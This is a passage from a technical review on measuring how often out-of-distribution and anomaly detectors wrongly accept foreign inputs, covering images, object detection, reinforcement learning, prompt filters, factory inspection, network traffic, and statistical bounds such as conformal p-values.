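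Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately, because an average would hide them. If a detector accepts 20% of the images in each of NINCO's 64 categories and 100% of black images, adding black images as a 65th category raises the mean acceptance rate only from 20% to 21.2%.

This fault is easy to fix once someone knows about it. For example, Wisell and Sekeh discard any picture with extreme average brightness or nearly uniform pixels before running any detector. The unit tests show which simple filters a detector needs, but they reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

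### Reporting the worst dataset

De la Jara and colleagues recommend that researchers report a detector's error rate on its worst dataset as well as its average. This takes little extra work once a detector has been run on several datasets, and it can change which detector they choose. Mahalanobis has a slightly lower average error rate than NegLabel (35% versus 37%) but a higher rate on its worst dataset (96% versus 89%). Both worst-dataset rates are too high for either detector to be relied on.

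The worst case is most informative for someone who doesn't know what data a detector will be used on. For a satellite operator, who does know, Mahalanobis is clearly better, regardless of how it performs on ImageNet.

A worst-case figure also depends heavily on which datasets are tested. Adding a dataset can raise it but never lower it, so a detector tested on three datasets will tend to look safer than one tested on seventeen. A single contaminated dataset can determine the worst-case figure, as the DomainNet drawings may have done for MaxLogit, but it would affect an average less.

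The figures in the first table are the worst over ID datasets, but each is an average over several OOD sets, so the rate on a single OOD set can be higher. With CLIP and ImageNet, MCM's average of 60.7% in the larger run includes 31.9% on iNaturalist plants and 88.7% on SSB-hard. A user whose ID data are fixed needs to know how the rate varies across OOD sets, so a paper should report the rate for each pair of ID and OOD datasets as well as the highest rate.

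### Testing again after a change

The other recommendation is to retest a detector whenever the ID data or the network changes. Retesting a post-hoc detector takes little computation because it doesn't require retraining the classifier. Obtaining the OOD data takes more work, since a clinic has to collect and label images that the detector should reject.

Wisell and Sekeh's experiment suggests that a small sample can prevent the worst mistakes. Their system, SABRE, has three language-model agents that choose detectors for each image and combine the scores. It gives each detector a weight based on its AUROC on a labelled sample, normally 150 images:

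weight = max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

A detector with an AUROC of 74% gets a weight of 0.48, and one at or below 50% gets zero. On the bowel tissue with CLIP ViT-B/16, these weights raised the system's AUROC from 51.8% to 76.3%. The agents' choices contributed little, since picking detectors at random with the same weights gave 76.6%. Using all nine detectors with the weights gave 78.7%, and the best single detector reached 79.9%. A clinic with a labelled sample could pick the detector that did best on it, but Wisell and Sekeh don't report how well that rule works.

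Even 50 labelled images were enough to give the four inverted detectors a weight of zero. Measuring an error rate with so few images is much harder. If 25 of the 50 are out-of-distribution, each additional one that a detector accepts raises its measured error rate by four percentage points.

The labelled OOD images also came from the same three tissue types as the test images. If a clinic tests its detector with keratoses, the result may not apply to the next unfamiliar condition. Retesting after every known change also doesn't help with changes that nobody notices, such as a supplier's update to the camera software. Testing on a fixed schedule would catch some of those, but the clinic would have to collect and label new images each time.

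## How is false acceptance measured outside image classification?

A detector attached to an image classifier makes one decision per image, so counting its false acceptances is simple. In other fields, a detector may judge one object in a street scene, one moment in a robot's run or one network connection. The choice of unit affects which mistakes the count can include.

### Objects that never get a box

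An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each one. It starts with about a thousand candidate boxes and discards those below a confidence threshold. An OOD detector then scores each remaining box and applies a second threshold, set to accept 95% of the boxes from ID images.

The usual benchmark for object detection assumes that its OOD images show none of the trained classes, so every box on them must be wrong. FPR95 is the share of those boxes that the OOD detector accepts. An unknown object with no box has no score, so it cannot affect FPR95 or AUROC. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025) gives the example of a system that overlooks camels and mistakes something else for a car. If the OOD detector rejects the "car", both metrics improve, although the camels are still undetected. Such misses are common. After training on driving scenes, Faster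 R-CNN, a standard object detector, drew no boxes on 59% of the images in one OOD set.

Open-set metrics start from the labelled objects instead of the boxes. A box matches an object if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. Each unknown object then has one of three outcomes:

- The system finds it, meaning that a box matches it and the OOD detector rejects the box. The share of objects found is the *unknown recall*.
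- The system mislabels it, meaning that a box matches it and the OOD detector accepts the box as a known class. This share is the *normalized open-set error* (nOSE).
- The system ignores it, because no box matches it.

Some of the results show how far these measures can diverge from FPR95:

| Object detector and training data | OOD images | Score | OOD boxes accepted (FPR95) | Objects found | Objects mislabelled (nOSE) |
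|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR, driving scenes | OpenImages | Mahalanobis | 1.1% | 14.9% | 0.0% |
| RT-DETR, driving scenes | OpenImages | MSP | 57.2% | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, 20 everyday classes | COCO, similar objects | Energy | 45.5% | 24.8% | 16.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, 20 everyday classes | COCO, dissimilar objects | Energy | 56.2% | 9.9% | 9.8% |

Despite an FPR95 of only 1.1%, that system found just 14.9% of the unknown objects and ignored roughly 79–85% of them. The exact share it ignored is uncertain because found and mislabelled objects add up to 14.9% with the Mahalanobis score but 20.6% with the energy score, although both scores were applied to the same boxes.

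Faster R-CNN found more of the objects that resembled its known classes and also mislabelled more of them. It was more likely to draw no box around dissimilar objects. In image classification, by contrast, the OOD images that look least like the training data are usually the easiest to detect.

FPR95 is still a fair way to compare OOD scores, because an OOD score doesn't affect whether the detector misses a box. Someone deciding whether a car can drive safely also needs to know about the ignored objects. Montoya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of metric, partly because open-set metrics require complete labels. Only 12.4% of the boxes rejected by the system in the first row matched a labelled unknown object, but some of the others may have contained unlabelled objects. The results also depend on the first confidence threshold, since lowering it leaves more boxes to score.

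### Anomalies that develop over time

For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, an anomaly can begin partway through a run, so it matters how soon the detector raises an alarm. In the moon-landing task of *OOD-RL-Bench*, each anomaly starts at step 166 of 500, which leaves 334 steps to detect it. The benchmark tests eight detectors on nine anomalies, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine control, with 20 runs of each.

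The anomaly is the positive class, and the unit is one time step. FPR95 is therefore the share of normal steps that would cause a false alarm at a threshold that catches 95% of anomalous steps. The benchmark separately measures the delay between the start of the anomaly and the first alarm, using a threshold set on normal runs. If no alarm comes, it records a delay of 334 steps. These are averages over the nine anomalies:

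| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM (error in predicting the next state) | 87.4% | 37.8% | 272 |
| Time-series features (statistics of recent steps) | 83.9% | 38.4% | 49 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.9% | 74.3% | 109 |
| CUSUM (running total of deviations) | 49.5% | 80.6% | 146 |

PEDM has the best AUROC and the longest delay of all eight detectors. Much of the delay comes from its threshold, which is the highest score it gave to a held-out set of normal steps. Most of the other detectors use a high percentile of normal scores, which is easier to exceed. PEDM could raise alarms sooner with a lower threshold, but it would also raise more false alarms.

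A detector can have a short delay without being accurate. CUSUM is no better than chance at ranking anomalous steps above normal ones, yet its average delay is about half of PEDM's. A detector that raised alarms at random would often raise one soon after an anomaly began. A delay is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, which FPR95 doesn't provide because it uses a different threshold.

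The detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest false alarm rate at 95% detection (FPR95) for eight of the nine anomalies. The exception was a fault that changes the lander's motion only when the main engine fires. PEDM had the best AUROC for this fault, 63.6%, but its FPR95 was 87.6%. Time-series features had a lower AUROC, 48.9%, and a lower FPR95, 76.4%, but neither detector would be usable. As with images, detectors with similar AUROCs can have very different FPR95s. The best detector for the stuck engine control had an AUROC of 91.9% and an FPR95 of 50.9%, while the best one for a constant change in the lander's motion had an AUROC of 92.7% and an FPR95 of 17.0%.

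The false-acceptance rate can be very different when counted per run instead of per step. On the main-engine fault, PEDM's average delay was the full 334 steps, so it gave no useful warning in any of the 20 runs, and its false-acceptance rate per run was effectively 100% at its alarm threshold. At the threshold used for FPR95, its false-acceptance rate per step is 5% by definition.

### Prompts to language models

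A filter for a language model can treat safe prompts as ID and harmful ones as OOD. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built such a filter, T3, from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. Three existing models turn each prompt into vectors, and T3 measures how these lie among the vectors of safe prompts. It flags a prompt if the measurements are unusual.

Harmful prompts are the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. Every filter set this way accepts 5% of the harmful prompts, so the filters differ only in how many safe prompts they block.

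The table shows false alarms for one of T3's two versions and for the best of the other systems on each dataset:

| Source of harmful text | T3 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| CivilComments | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| XSTest | 87.6% | 73.8% |

T3 performs much better than competing methods on some datasets and worse on others. The paper's introduction overstates the gap by giving the best competing rates as 75.2% on OffensEval and 61.7% on Davidson. The paper's own results include lower rates for Perspective API, a commercial filter, of 51.7% on OffensEval and 10.7% on Davidson. T3 therefore reduces false alarms on Davidson about threefold, rather than the nearly eighteenfold reduction implied by the introduction's figures.

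Several competing filters have an FPR95 of exactly 100%, mostly because they output only "safe" or "unsafe", which gives many prompts tied scores. If a filter labels fewer than 95% of harmful prompts "unsafe", it can reach 95% only by flagging every prompt. When Ganguly and colleagues instead used the probability behind one filter's labels, its FPR95 on OffensEval fell from 100% to 70.0%.

T3's best results may also reflect where the text came from. OffensEval and Davidson consist of tweets, while the safe prompts are mostly requests to an assistant. A detector could separate the two by style without recognising harm, much as image detectors can respond to resizing. A test with harmless tweets as safe examples would help settle this. On OR-Bench, which uses safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, T3's two versions had false-alarm rates of 22.2% and 25.2%, compared with 14.8% for the best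 other filter.

These figures only bound the false-acceptance rate at 95% acceptance of safe prompts. On OffensEval, T3 catches 95% of harmful text while flagging 2.0% of safe prompts, so it would miss at most 5% of harmful text if it flagged 5% of safe prompts. On AdvBench, it has to flag 17.3% of safe prompts to catch 95% of harmful text, so if it flagged only 5%, it would miss at least 5% of harmful text, and possibly far more.

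### Defects on a production line

In industrial inspection, defect-free products are ID, and researchers often report recall, which here is the share of defects detected. The miss rate is 1 minus recall. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, set thresholds on 150 defect-free images, aiming for at most 10% false alarms. The detector with the highest AUROC, 97.4%, raised false alarms on 6.8% of normal images and missed 29.3% of small point defects. (The AUROC covers all types of defect, so the two figures don't describe exactly the same images.)

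Across repeats of the test with different normal images for fitting and calibration, the AUROC varied by only about 0.6 points, while the miss rate ranged from 12.1% to 54.5%. The test included only 33 images with point defects, so each additional miss raised the rate by three points.

The miss rate also depends on whether the detector has to find the defect or only flag the image. In one test, a detector called PatchCore scored 41 defective images three times each, with different normal images for fitting and calibration each time. It raised an alarm in 43 of the 123 trials, a miss rate of 65%. But the patch it scored as most suspicious overlapped the defect in only three of those 43. If a detection also has to locate the defect, the miss rate rises to 98%.

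Overlap can also happen by chance. The detector with the 97.4% AUROC both flagged an image and overlapped its defect 68.7% of the time. When Deng compared the same suspicious patches with defect locations from other images, the figure was 68.0%. Nearly all of the overlap could therefore come from defects appearing in similar places.

Many inspection studies instead report the *per-region overlap* (PRO) score. As *Anomaly Detection via Self-organizing Map* (2021) explains, PRO averages the share of each defect's pixels that the detector marks, so a scratch counts as much as a large stain. It then averages the result over thresholds at which the detector wrongly marks between 0% and 30% of normal pixels. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models often differ by less than one percentage point on this kind of score on older benchmarks. Like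 AUROC, PRO doesn't give the share of defective products that would pass at a factory's chosen threshold.

### Attacks and unknown network traffic

Network monitors handle so many connections that even a 5% false-alarm rate can be too high. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, set thresholds to flag 1% of normal traffic. Four models caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families they had trained on. Zaro then removed one of six attack families from the training data at a time and tested the models on it:

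| Model | Average share of unseen attacks missed |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 23.8% |
| XGBoost | 59.8% |
| 1D-CNN | 74.2% |
| FT-Transformer | 77.2% |

These are false-acceptance rates at 99% acceptance of normal traffic, so they would be lower at the 95% that image benchmarks use.

A different approach is to fix the share of all traffic that the detector rejects, as Meiri, Dubin and colleagues, in *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, do. They tested ODIN and GradBP, which scores an input by the size of a gradient in the network, on a classifier that separates harmless traffic from malware:

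| All traffic rejected | OOD traffic missed by ODIN | OOD traffic missed by GradBP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 70% |
| 30% | 34% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 2% |

This is convenient for a user who knows how much traffic they can afford to lose, but the miss rate then depends on the mix of traffic:

share rejected = π × (share of OOD rejected) + (1 − π) × (share of ID rejected)

The published rates imply that π, the OOD share, was about a quarter. At 10% rejection, even a perfect detector would therefore have missed about 60% of the OOD traffic, so the two detectors did better than their miss rates of about 70% suggest. The misses could still be serious, because when ODIN rejected 31% of traffic, the classifier labelled 659 of the 661 missed OOD samples as harmless, although the OOD dataset was mostly malware.

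### Names for the same error

Manufacturers may call a missed defect an escape, and *Flow Mismatching* (2026) says false negatives let defects "escape inspection". The harm from an escape depends on what happens next. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) points out that a second inspection may catch a faulty part, while a missed bacterium in food could put someone in hospital.

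| Field | What the system wrongly accepts | Common names | Where to find the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | OOD image | false positive or false negative, depending on the positive class | FPR95, if ID is positive |
| Object detection | box around an unknown object | open-set error | nOSE, as a share of all unknown objects |
| Reinforcement learning | anomalous step or run | missed detection, false negative | 1 − true positive rate |
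| Language-model prompts | harmful prompt | false negative | 1 − true positive rate |
| Industrial inspection | defective product | miss, escape, false negative | 1 − recall |
| Network traffic | attack or unknown traffic | missed detection, false negative, false acceptance | 1 − detection rate |
| Biometrics | impostor | false acceptance, false match | false acceptance rate or false match rate |

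In biometrics, the false match rate applies to a single comparison, such as one fingerprint against one stored print. The false acceptance rate applies to a whole attempt to gain access, which may allow several tries, so the two rates can differ for the same scanner. An impostor's print is an ordinary fingerprint that may closely resemble the system's training data, but the system must still reject it because it belongs to the wrong person.

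## How precisely can the rate be known, and can it be guaranteed?

Every error rate in the previous sections is an estimate from a limited number of test inputs. If a researcher tests n independent OOD inputs and the detector accepts a share p of them, the standard error of that share is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

In about 95% of such tests, the measured rate will lie within 1.96 standard errors of the rate for an unlimited supply of similar inputs. This margin is widest when p is 50%, where it is plus or minus 3.8 percentage points for the 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k. The 65.0% that Rozumnyi and colleagues report for EVA02-L therefore has a range of roughly 61–69%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The margin is about 0.4 points for the 49,000 images in SSB-hard and about 16 points for Deng's miss rate of 29.3% on 33 small defects.

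When two detectors see the same images, the precision of the gap between their rates depends on how often one accepts an image that the other rejects. If this happens on d of n images, the standard error of the gap is about √d / n. DINOv3-7B's best rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k is 0.6 points lower than EVA02-L's, a difference of four images. If the two disagreed on 100 images, the standard error would be 1.5 points, more than twice the gap.

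The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but test sets often contain many pictures of the same thing. NINCO's 5,879 images would give a margin of at most 1.3 points if they were independent, but they come from only 64 categories, and one detector's error rates across these ranged from 0% to 98%. If a researcher treats the categories as a sample of those a detector might encounter, and their error rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin for the average rate across categories is 7.4 points.

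### When a test finds no errors

If a detector rejects every OOD input in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of seeing no errors. With a true rate of β, the chance of n correct rejections in a row is (1 − β)ⁿ, so

(1 − β)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives β ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n is the natural logarithm of 20. The brain-scan detector described earlier made one mistake across 50 brain scans and 50 foreign images. Even if that mistake was on a brain scan, so that the detector rejected all 50 foreign images, its false-acceptance rate on such images could be as high as 6%. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 images without an error, and below 0.1% takes about 3,000. One accepted image raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

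### The dataset, the threshold and the training run

These intervals treat the OOD dataset, the threshold and the network as fixed. The choice of dataset can matter far more than sampling error, and testing on more iNaturalist plant images would not show how well a detector performs on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

Setting the threshold on a limited number of ID images adds further uncertainty. If a clinic uses 1,000 held-out images to find the 95% threshold, the share of new ID images it accepts will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.4%. For detector A in the earlier examples, this corresponds to false-acceptance rates from 35% to 46%, a wider range than the sampling error from 655 OOD images.

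Retraining a classifier can also change the error rate, even when its accuracy barely changes. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed, which determines choices such as the network's initial weights. The accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. They then tested seven detectors on the house numbers in SVHN. They don't state which class is positive, so the false-acceptance rates below assume that it is ID. LOF (local outlier factor) compares the density of features around an input with the density around its neighbours.

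| Detector | Mean false-acceptance rate | Gap between best and worst run | Rank among seven, by AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 80.7% | 46.7 points | 1st to 7th |
| Mahalanobis | 73.7% | 39.8 points | 4th to 7th |
| LOF (Euclidean distance) | 62.3% | 50.0 points | 1st to 4th |
| MSP | 74.5% | 7.5 points | 1st to 3rd |
| Maximum logit | 76.8% | 9.7 points | 1st to 5th |

A researcher who trained one network could have reported KNN as the best detector or the worst, depending on the seed. Sampling error can't explain this, because with the network fixed, no detector's rate varied by more than 2.7 points across 100 random draws of 10,000 OOD images. For one detector, the standard deviation was 0.46 points, close to the 0.48 that the formula gives.

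Szyc and colleagues suggest that the classifier stays stable across retraining, while the estimated distribution of the ID features does not. Feature-based detectors rely on this estimate, which they have to make in about 2,000 dimensions from 5,000 images per class. MSP and the maximum logit use the classifier's outputs and varied much less.

KNN's AUROC spanned 50 points across the ten seeds, which is probably an extreme case. In another experiment, the team trained ten somewhat more accurate ResNets on different splits of the data. KNN's AUROC then spanned 12 points, but its rank still varied from first to sixth. Rankings were steadier with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, where energy, maximum logit and MSP took the top three places in the same order for all ten seeds. In Deng's 2026 factory tests, the miss rate also varied widely with the choice of normal images.

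Szyc and colleagues recommend training the model several times and reporting an interval, though they acknowledge that this takes a lot of compute for large models. Even ten runs can leave a lot of uncertainty, as with KNN, whose mean false-acceptance rate in the table has a margin of about 14 points either way. That uncertainty affects claims about KNN as a method, but a clinic that uses one particular network can measure that network's rate directly.

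### Why ID data can control false rejection

The false-rejection rate α depends only on the ID distribution and the threshold, so a clinic can control it without any OOD pictures. Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, define the p-value of a score s as the probability that an ID input scores s or lower:

p-value = P( S(X) ≤ s | H₀ )

If the scores are continuous, the p-values of ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rejecting inputs with a p-value of 0.05 or less therefore rejects 5% of ID inputs.

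The clinic doesn't know the exact distribution of ID scores, so it can't calculate this probability. A *conformal p-value* replaces the probability with a count:

1. Set aside n ID pictures that played no part in building the network or the detector, and score them. These are the calibration pictures.
2. Score the new picture, and let k be the number of calibration pictures that score the same or lower.
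3. Calculate p = (k + 1) / (n + 1).
4. Reject the new picture if p is at most α.

Suppose the calibration pictures are the 20 ID pictures from the earlier worked example, whose lowest scores are 0.41, 0.52 and 0.58. For a new picture that scores 0.39, k is 0 and p is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the detector rejects it at α = 5%. For one that scores 0.46, k is 1 and p is 2/21, or 9.5%, so the detector accepts it. The rule therefore rejects only pictures that score below 0.41.

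If a new ID picture comes from the same distribution as the 20 calibration pictures, each of the 21 is equally likely to have the lowest score. The new picture therefore has a 1/21 chance of scoring lowest, which keeps the false rejection rate below 5%. This holds for any ID distribution and any detector, including one that gives random scores.

Without this correction, false rejection would be too high. The earlier threshold of 0.52 accepted 95% of those 20 pictures, but a new ID picture has a 2/21 chance, or 9.5%, of scoring below the second-lowest of 20. But the correction also lowers the threshold to 0.41, which raises false acceptance in the example from eight of the 20 OOD pictures to ten. With fewer than 19 calibration pictures, p can never be as low as 5%, so the detector would accept everything.

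The conformal guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets a clinic might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) warns that the results can be systematically invalid for a large fraction of users who have an "unlucky" set. With 20 calibration pictures, 36% of clinics would have an actual false-rejection rate above 5%, and 12% would have one above 10%. With 1,000 pictures, 95% of clinics would have a rate between about 3.7% and 6.4%.

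The same paper constructs stricter p-values that are valid, with high probability, for the user's particular calibration set. A simple version uses the lowest calibration score as the threshold. With 59 calibration pictures, this gives 95% confidence that the detector rejects no more than 5% of ID inputs, by the same calculation as the 3/n rule.

*The Signal in the Noise* also proves a limit on the false rejection rate for a particular calibration set, but it is loose. With 5,000 calibration images and a 5% target, the formula guarantees only that the rate is below about 20%, at 95% confidence. In the paper's test on CIFAR-10, the measured rate stayed close to the target.

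All these guarantees require the new ID inputs to resemble the calibration data. The usual condition, as stated in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (Karzanov and Detyniecki, 2026), is that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Their method uses one calibration set to guide training, which breaks this condition, so they keep a separate set for the final test. A clinic that changed its camera after calibration would also break exchangeability.

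### Why ID data cannot control false acceptance

No amount of ID data gives a similar guarantee for β, the false-acceptance rate. Take any detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs, and let A be the set of all inputs it accepts. Now suppose that the foreign inputs follow the ID distribution restricted to A:

p_out(x) = p_in(x) / 0.95 if x is in A, and 0 otherwise

The foreign distribution differs from the ID distribution because 5% of ID inputs lie outside A and no foreign inputs do. But the detector accepts every foreign input, so β is 100%. Adding ID data or improving the detector changes A, but the same construction works for the new A.

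The example is contrived. In the clinic, these "foreign" pictures would be ordinary moles and melanomas without the 5% that the detector scores as most unusual, and accepting them would do no harm. If OOD means showing no training class, they aren't OOD. Even with exact knowledge of p_out, a detector that rejects 5% of ID inputs can reject at most 5.3% of the foreign ones, because the likelihood ratio is the same everywhere in A. The argument therefore rules out a guarantee against every other distribution but leaves open one against unfamiliar diseases.

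EVA02-L's best detector mistakenly accepts about 426 of the 655 foreign images in Fi-ImageNet-1k. If a new source supplied only those images, the false-acceptance rate would be 100%, and all of the classifier's labels would be wrong. An attacker who could query the detector could search for such images.

The problem remains if the hypotheses are reversed. *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) makes abstaining the default, so a Type I error is a wrong acceptance, and it sets a significance level to limit such errors. But its tests check whether an input's features are closer to one known class than to the others. A dog whose features lie among those of the cats would pass these tests, as well as the additional check that an input is not too far from the predicted class.

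### When would more training data be enough?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether an algorithm trained only on ID data can come as close as desired to the best detector available to it, given enough data. They call OOD detection *learnable* if one algorithm can do this for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in some collection. The extended version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives these results, among others:

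| Pairs of distributions that can occur | Is OOD detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Any pair | No |
| Any pair that does not overlap | For standard fully connected networks, only if the number of possible inputs is finite |
| Pairs with a finite number of ID distributions | Only if, for each ID distribution, one detector is nearly the best possible on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that can occur with it |

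Overlap between the ID and OOD distributions is a problem because the share of OOD inputs is unknown. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on ID inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on OOD inputs. To do well whatever the share, a single detector would have to avoid both kinds of error, which it can't do if the same input could have come from either distribution.

Even without overlap, a finite training set doesn't show exactly where the ID region ends, so an unfamiliar input could lie on either side of the boundary. Digital images satisfy the condition that the number of possible inputs is finite, but this helps little in practice because a CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, which allows 256³⁰⁷² images.

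Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened one of the negative results by proving that a lack of overlap is not enough even if the detector can take any form and the amount of data needed can vary from one distribution to another. They also found that it is enough for every OOD input to lie more than a known distance d from the ID region. A detector that accepts only inputs within d of a training example then has a false-acceptance rate of exactly zero, and its false-rejection rate falls as the training data fill the ID region.

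That guarantee is real but hard to use. The number of examples needed grows very quickly with dimension. Dividing each side of a cube into ten gives 1,000 cells in three dimensions and 10 billion in ten. Someone also has to know that there is a gap between foreign inputs and familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such a gap exists between ImageNet and ImageNet-O, and that it can appear in the features of a suitably trained network. The evidence for this is mixed, since the best detector for EVA02-L still accepts 18% of ImageNet-O, and Li and colleagues' small classifier gave dogs almost the same features as cats.

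Garov and Chaudhuri think that detectors may work in practice because real data have helpful properties that the worst cases lack. This is compatible with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. A developer who wants a guarantee has to say which out-of-distribution inputs it covers.

### Guarantees for a specified kind of foreign input

One way to do this is to assume how OOD inputs affect the score. Reehorst and Schniter convert scores so that ID inputs follow a standard normal distribution, then assume that OOD inputs have the same spread but a mean at least ε lower. With a single score and α at 5%, the threshold is −1.645. If ε is 3, the false-acceptance rate is at most 8.8%. That guarantee holds only if OOD inputs actually lower the mean by at least 3. If they lower it by only 1, the rate is 74%.

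When a detector uses several scores, the best way to combine them depends on how much foreign inputs lower each one, which is unknown. Reehorst and Schniter show that no single combination is best for all possible decreases.

To analyse β, *The Signal in the Noise* makes the more specific assumption that its flow turns OOD images into normal draws with a variance of a², instead of the 1 expected for ID images. It also assumes a perfect flow and unlimited calibration data. The test for correlation can't detect a change of scale, so β depends mainly on how often the test for normality fails to detect the changed variance.

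The paper gives no numerical bound, but even a simpler test would catch most such inputs. With 3,072 numbers per image, a test that measured only their standard deviation would miss about 3% of these OOD images if a were 1.05 and α were 5%. Real OOD images can be much harder to detect. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the actual detector had an AUROC of only 67.1% on celebrity portraits, so a bound for one simple kind of change is of little use for estimating the error rate on real images.

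A clinic can replace some of these assumptions with data by having people label a random sample of the inputs it receives. The sample has to include accepted inputs, because all false acceptances are among them. If the sample contains 59 OOD pictures and the detector rejects them all, the clinic can be 95% confident that its false-acceptance rate is below about 5%. But if only 1% of inputs are OOD, finding 59 of them means labelling about 5,900 pictures.

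The clinic can also use the labels to adjust its threshold, but the limit on β must then account for the number of thresholds tried. If the clinic tests ten thresholds fixed in advance and picks one that accepts none of the labelled OOD pictures, the limit rises from 3/n to about 5.3/n. In either case, the guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and future OOD inputs follow the same distribution as the labelled ones, so it would not cover a condition that first appeared the following year.

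A developer can avoid assumptions about the distribution by certifying individual images, which means proving that small changes to an image, within a stated limit, can't raise its score by more than a known amount. Suppose that amount is 0.10 for the detector in the worked example, which has a threshold of 0.52. Any OOD picture that scores below 0.42 will then stay rejected after such a change. Ten of the 20 OOD pictures score that low, so if someone altered all 20 within the limit, the detector would accept at most 50% of them, compared with 40% of the originals. The certificate covers slightly altered copies of these pictures, even if an attacker chose the changes, but it doesn't cover a new photograph of the same condition.
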